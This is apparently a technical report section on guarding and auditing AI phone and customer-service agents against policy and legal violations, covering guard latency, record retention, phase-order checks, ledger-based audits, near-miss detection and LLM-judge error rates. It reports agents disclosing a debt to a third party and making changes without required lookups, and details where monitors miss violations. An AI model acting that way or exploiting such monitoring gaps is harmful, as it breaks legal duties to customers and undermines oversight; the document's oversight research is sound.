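A guard also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. PolicyGuide lets the conversation continue if its model returns an error. For disclosures, withholding the information is the safer default, because the agent can give Ruiz her balance a minute later but can't undo disclosing it to her brother.

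### Delay on a live call

A guard that uses a language model can cause a noticeable pause, whereas one written in code adds milliseconds. With GPT 5.4 as the guard, the typical delay for a change that PolicyGuard approved was 7.9 seconds, including the time the tool took to run. A smaller model cut the delay to 2.6 seconds, but the share of tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 58 to 52 percent. PolicyGuard usually runs once or twice in a conversation, so a phone agent could fill the pause by saying "one moment while I update that".

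PolicyGuide runs at every customer turn. It increased the average length of a retail conversation from 35 to 194 seconds and cost between 34 and 56 cents per conversation, depending on the domain. If the checks account for all the added time, each one took about 21 seconds, much longer than the one second or so that the Thai agent has to respond.

Chen and colleagues reduce the delay by running a second check only on conversations that their software flags for a conflict. This check reviews each change before it takes effect. In their main retail test, every flagged conversation did contain a conflict. The method improved results on the flagged tasks, but its effect on the full set of tasks was mixed.

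That saving may not carry over to regulated calls. A call in which someone says "I'm her brother" and asks for the balance looks simple, with one speaker and one debt. A system that looks for complicated requests would probably leave it on the fast path, with no check on the reply. Software could instead start the slower check whenever someone new speaks or anyone mentions a lawyer, a workplace or a relative. It would have to err on the side of checking too often, which would add some unnecessary delay.

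## Auditing transcripts after the conversation

An audit can take hours and use the whole trace, including what people said later in the call, whereas a guard has to decide before the caller hears the reply. The audit comes too late to keep Ana Ruiz's balance from her brother, but it can show the collector that its agent disclosed the balance. It can also check old calls against a rule written after they took place.

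### What companies have to keep

Regulation F requires a debt collector to keep any record that is evidence of whether it complied, until three years after its last collection activity on the debt. It must keep call recordings for three years from the date of the call, according to the CFPB's *§ 1006.100 Record retention*. A collector doesn't have to record calls or create records just to prove that it complied, but it must keep any records from its ordinary business that could show compliance or a violation. The section doesn't mention AI agents, but their messages, tool calls and blocked actions seem to be records of this kind.

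The two retention periods can leave a gap. Suppose the collector records its call to Ruiz on November 10, 2026, and keeps collecting until June 2028. It may delete the recording in November 2029, but it apparently has to keep a transcript until June 2031. If it deletes the recording as soon as it's allowed to, nobody could check the transcript against the audio for the last year and a half.

HIPAA's retention rule, in the eCFR's *§ 164.530 Administrative requirements*, requires a hospital to keep its privacy policies for six years after they were last in effect, but it doesn't mention recordings. The written policy on what an agent may disclose probably counts as one of these policies, and an auditor needs the version that applied on the day of the call. Patients can also ask for a list of disclosures from the past six years. However, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.528 Accounting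 of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) exempts disclosures for payment, so Robin Keller's billing call needn't appear on the list. If the agent had told her husband what the neurologist found, that would hardly count as a disclosure for payment, but the hospital could list it only after discovering it.

Banks must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. The eCFR's *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires them to keep the record of how they resolved a discrepancy for only five years after making it. If an account stays open for ten years, the bank may discard its explanation of a conflicting birth date but must still keep the date itself.

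None of these rules requires a full transcript of every conversation. A company that wants to audit its agents therefore has to keep more than the legal minimum.

### Accurate but too early

An auditor who grades each reply by itself will miss some violations. In the copay example from Kulkarni and colleagues, the agent gave its replies in the wrong order, which an auditor can't see from any single reply.

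Their method, phase-level evaluation, divides a conversation into required steps called phases, such as confirming identity or checking coverage. For each phase j, the auditor records the turn bⱼ at which it first begins and the turn fⱼ at which someone first validly completes it. A call passes if every required phase is complete and, for each safety-critical pair in which phase i must come before phase j,

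fᵢ < bⱼ

Because the auditor keeps the earliest start time for each step, the agent can't hide a premature disclosure by following the proper procedure later. A step can also become unnecessary. For example, the agent doesn't need to ask about a drug's copay if the insurer restricts the drug.

Kulkarni and colleagues applied the method to a real call in which an AI agent phoned an insurer about a patient's benefits. The agent completed every required phase, but the call failed because the coverage phase began at turn 42, before the identity phase finished at turn 52. That verdict is strict, because the insurer's representative didn't confirm the coverage until turn 80. Asking about coverage early is less serious than reading out a copay to a stranger, and an auditor could separate the two by treating the question and the disclosure as different phases.

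More seriously, the method doesn't detect when a permission ends. It records only the first time someone confirms their identity, so if Ruiz confirms hers and then hands her brother the phone, everything the agent tells him will pass the audit. A designer could fix this by requiring a new identity phase whenever a new person speaks.

The evidence for the method is limited. Kulkarni and colleagues applied it only to the insurance call and a staged doctor-patient interview, and they don't report how often it misses violations or raises false alarms.

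### Reading each trace once

When a rule changes, a company may want to check thousands of stored conversations against it. Having a model reread every trace for every rule is expensive. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative in which a writer model reads each trace once, without knowing which policies will be checked later. The writer produces a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did, with names, amounts and results but no verdict. A reader model then uses only the ledger to check one policy at a time and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

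For customer service, the researchers sampled 300 of the 1,980 τ-bench runs that the benchmark's makers had released. They wrote seven policies, each forbidding one completed action, such as cancelling a reservation or exchanging an item. They measured accuracy by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant run, counting ties as half.

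| What the reader receives | AUC, policy close to the tool's name | AUC, policy in plain words | Tokens for all seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger (12-billion-parameter model) | 0.938 | 0.920 | 13,720 |
| Full trace (same model) | 0.830 | 0.769 | 29,657 |
| Full trace (31-billion-parameter model) | 0.929 | 0.829 | Not reported |
| List of tool calls extracted by code (12-billion-parameter model) | 0.963 | 0.932 | 3,050 |

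The reported averages imply that writing a ledger took about 5,160 tokens and checking it took 1,220, while each rereading took 4,240. For k policies, the ledger is cheaper when

5,160 + 1,220k < 4,240k

which holds from the second policy on. The saving depends on the policies arriving one at a time. In another test, when the researchers put ten policies into one request, rereading cost about the same as the ledger and was about as accurate.

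The list extracted by code was the cheapest and most accurate. It had an advantage, though, because in half of the runs the other methods worked from text that left out the tool calls.

All seven policies concern only whether something happened, whereas a permission rule depends on whether it was allowed given what people had said, so the reader has to combine facts. Two further τ-bench policies required combining facts, one about changing two or more orders and one about charges or refunds totalling more than $100. The ledger scored 0.825 on these two policies, and the same model rereading the trace scored 0.823. The larger model reached 0.905, and the extracted list did no better than guessing. The ledger may therefore save money without improving accuracy for rules like those in the legal cases.

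Ledgers also omit who did what. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, they often recorded a change to a phone's settings without recording that the customer had made it. This happened with roaming in 14 compliant runs, and the reader wrongly accused the agent in 12 of them. A ledger of Ruiz's call that recorded "balance disclosed" but not to whom would be useless for checking the rule that matters most. In the study's other main dataset, on office tasks, ledgers did worse than rereading on policies about the content of messages. Nagarajan and colleagues advise companies to keep the original traces, because every later check will miss whatever the ledger leaves out.

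The study's original answer key missed some policy violations. The script that labelled the runs used identifiers to match each tool call to its result, but most τ-bench runs reuse identifiers, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. The researchers found the error when they independently rewrote the labelling rules and compared the output. Pairing each call with the result that followed it added between one and seven violations to five of the seven policies, and raised the count for the $100 policy from 64 to 79. The figures above use the corrected labels.

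### Lucky agents

An agent can skip a required check and still make the right decision, for example by booking a driving test without checking the customer's age when the customer is in fact old enough. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) built an audit in *Near-Miss* to find such cases in airline tasks, such as when an agent cancels a flight and takes the customer's word for when she booked it.

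The audit uses the guard code that ToolGuard generates from a written policy, but runs it after the conversation. For each change the agent made, it runs the code to see which lookups the policy depends on. It then checks whether each lookup, or another that returned the same information, appears earlier in the trace. If not, the change counts as a near miss.

The researchers ran six models on a corrected set of τ²-bench's airline tasks, 200 runs per model. Of the runs in which the agent changed a record, between 8.4 percent (Qwen2.5-72b) and 17.3 percent (GPT-5 chat) ended in the right state but contained a near miss. The most common lapse was moving a customer to a new flight without first checking that it was available. Models with more outright violations didn't clearly have more near misses, so a company can't infer one rate from the other.

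These rates depend heavily on the code that searches the trace. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7 percent. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same cases. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found them all, but most of the cases it flagged were false alarms, which would have put the rate at 17 percent for one agent and 20 percent for the other.

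The PolicyGuide paper reports a version of this measure that counts individual changes instead of whole runs. In successful airline tasks, the share of changes that lacked a required lookup was 25.4 percent for the unguarded agent, 32.5 percent with PolicyGuard and 15.6 percent with PolicyGuide. A guard can therefore improve results without making the agent check more.

Rabinovich and colleagues deliberately leave out rules about disclosure and about asking for confirmation, but the idea also applies to speech. If a collector's agent mentions the debt to whoever answers and that person happens to be Ruiz, it hasn't disclosed anything to a third party, but it will when her brother answers. An audit that reports near misses separately from violations would show the collector the problem before that happens.

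### How often an LLM judge is wrong

Checking rules about meaning usually requires an LLM judge, and CXBench reports unusually detailed figures on one such judge. An expert reviewed 120 traces and compared their own findings with the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge passed the trace | Judge failed the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed it | 23 | 4 |
| Expert failed it | 10 | 83 |

The judge was right on 106 of the 120 traces (88 percent), but 10 of the 33 traces it passed should have failed (30 percent). The two figures differ so much because few traces were compliant. A judge that failed every trace would have been right 77.5 percent of the time. Correct failures made up 83 of this judge's 106 correct verdicts, while 10 of its 14 mistakes were among the few traces it passed.

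How far a company can trust a pass depends on how often its agent complies. Let p be the share of compliant calls. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the share of its passes that are wrong is

(1 − p) × 10/93 ÷ [(1 − p) × 10/93 + p × 23/27]

In these traces p = 0.225, which gives the 30 percent above. At p = 0.9, only 1.4 percent of passes would be wrong, but about 60 percent of the judge's fail verdicts would be false alarms. A judge that works well on one agent can therefore overwhelm reviewers with false alarms on a better agent.

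The expert's comparison was used to refine the judge, and all 120 development traces came from one agent, so the judge would probably make more errors on new conversations. The sample also included only 33 passes, so the true share of wrong passes could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 47 percent. Yu and colleagues found that a newer judge reached the same process verdict on 92 percent of 720 traces, but agreement between two models doesn't show that either is correct.

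### An audit of one call

Suppose that when the agent called Ruiz on Tuesday, she had instead discussed only the card debt and asked it to call again on Thursday. The agent calls on November 12, and the collector audits the conversation afterwards.

A model first lists every statement that could be a trigger, with the speaker and the exact words. Code then rebuilds the permission state by applying Regulation F to the facts after each trigger. Finally, the audit compares each statement the agent made with the permission state at that moment.

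| Turn | What happens | Permission state | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent gives its name and asks for Ruiz | Must not mention a debt | Complies |
| 2 | A woman says, "This is Ana" | May discuss the card; must say that it is a debt collector | Trigger |
| 3 | The agent says that it is a debt collector and that she owes $1,240 | As at turn 2 | Complies |
| 4 | She goes to answer the door. A man says, "I'm her brother. How much is it?" | Must not discuss the debt with him | Trigger |
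| 5 | "It's $1,240." | As at turn 4 | Violates § 1006.6(d)(1) |
| 6 | Ruiz comes back and says, "I can't talk now" | May ask when would suit her; probably must not go on | Trigger |
| 7 | "Could we just finish this now?" | As at turn 6 | Needs a person's decision |

At turn 5 the agent repeats a true statement that was lawful at turn 3. An accuracy check would pass it, and so would an order check that looked only for the first confirmation of identity, because Ruiz confirmed her identity at turn 2, before the balance came up at turn 3. Checking the records wouldn't reveal the violation either, since the agent changed none. The audit catches it by determining again who is listening.

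An audit needs a third verdict besides pass and fail for cases like turn 7. The CFPB's example doesn't settle what Ruiz's remark at turn 6 means by itself, so a model limited to pass or fail would have to guess.

The audit also has to look for required statements that the agent never made. If the agent had not said it was a debt collector, no turn would contain an error, so the code has to keep a list of outstanding duties and check it when the call ends.

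Later turns can also reveal facts that the agent didn't have earlier. For example, the woman at turn 2 might turn out to be a cousin with the same name, which the agent didn't know at turn 3. The audit should record what the agent could have known as well as what was true, because in this case the collector would need a better identity check, and stricter instructions to the agent wouldn't help.

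AgentPex, the tool that Sharma and colleagues used to find violations in τ²-bench conversations, extracts the rules it checks from the agent's own instructions. This saves work, but the audit won't check for any legal duty that the instructions omit.

### Facts outside the transcript

Thursday's transcript doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to place the call. The call log shows a conversation about the card on Tuesday, so Thursday's call came too soon and the collector is presumed to have broken the rule. But Tuesday's transcript shows that Ruiz asked for Thursday's call, which restores the presumption that the collector complied. An auditor needs all three records, because the first two alone would lead to the wrong conclusion.

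Some violations leave no transcript, such as when a collector places eight calls in a week and nobody answers. The FDIC's *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act*, a chapter for bank examiners, notes that placing a call is an attempt to communicate even if the collector reaches nobody. A call log could reveal the violation, but only if the collector keeps one in the ordinary course of business.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty for the agent. An action can look normal, and even be requested by the user, yet break a policy because of a fact that isn't visible to the model, such as who a recipient really is. An auditor who reads only the agent's trace can't see that fact either. The collector should therefore store each trace with the account records as they stood during the call. Even this may not be enough if those records were out of date.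 If a letter from Ruiz's lawyer arrives at three o'clock and a clerk enters it at five, a call at four looks lawful in the account records, but the mailroom's records might show that the letter had already arrived.

Some of these outside facts are secret. To check whether the bank's agent avoided disclosing the report on Sam Whitlock, an auditor has to know that the bank filed one. The bank would have to restrict access to the audit and its findings as tightly as it restricts access to the report.

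### Speech-recognition errors

The record of an agent's words is usually reliable because the software produced them as text before speaking them, although a caller who interrupts may not hear the whole sentence. The record of the caller's words, which contain most triggers, is less reliable because it comes from speech recognition. If the software transcribed "Thursday" as "Tuesday" when Ruiz asked for a call, the audit would wrongly conclude that the agent had called without her consent. If it transcribed "can't" as "can" at turn 6, the audit would miss the trigger.

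Mistakes about who is speaking can do as much damage. Suppose the brother had said only "How much is it?" and the software had attributed the question to Ruiz. The transcript would contain no sign of a third party, so the audit would pass turn 5.

An overall word error rate is a poor measure of this risk, since most words aren't triggers. A collector would learn more by having people listen to some recordings and count the triggers the transcripts missed or added. It could also make a second, more careful transcript from the recording and compare it with the one the agent used during the call. If the two differ at a trigger, the agent probably misheard. If both contain "I'm her brother", the agent had the information and failed to act on it, so better speech recognition wouldn't have helped.

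Kulkarni and colleagues say that finding where each phase starts and ends in long, noisy calls is an unsolved problem. Their insurance call was transcribed from real audio, but they don't report how accurate the transcript was.

### Choosing which calls people review

People can't listen to every call, and a small random sample will usually miss rare violations. If a share v of calls contains a violation and people review n calls chosen at random, the chance that they find none is

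(1 − v)ⁿ

If one call in every 1,000 contains a violation, a review of 300 calls has a 74 percent chance of finding none. The collector would need to review about 3,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest sending human reviewers the calls in which a safety-critical step is at stake, the software is unsure, or someone uses unfamiliar phrasing. For a collector, those would include calls with a second voice or a mention of a lawyer or an employer. Reviewers would find more violations per hour this way, but the results wouldn't show how common violations are across all calls, so the collector would still need a random sample.

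That sample has to include calls the judge has passed. In the CXBench comparison, the judge missed ten violations, all among the 33 calls it passed. People who reviewed only the 87 calls it failed would have corrected four wrong verdicts but found none of the missed violations. Missed violations become harder to find as agents improve. With an agent that complied in 90 percent of calls and the same judge, reviewers would have to read about 72 passes, on average, to find one.
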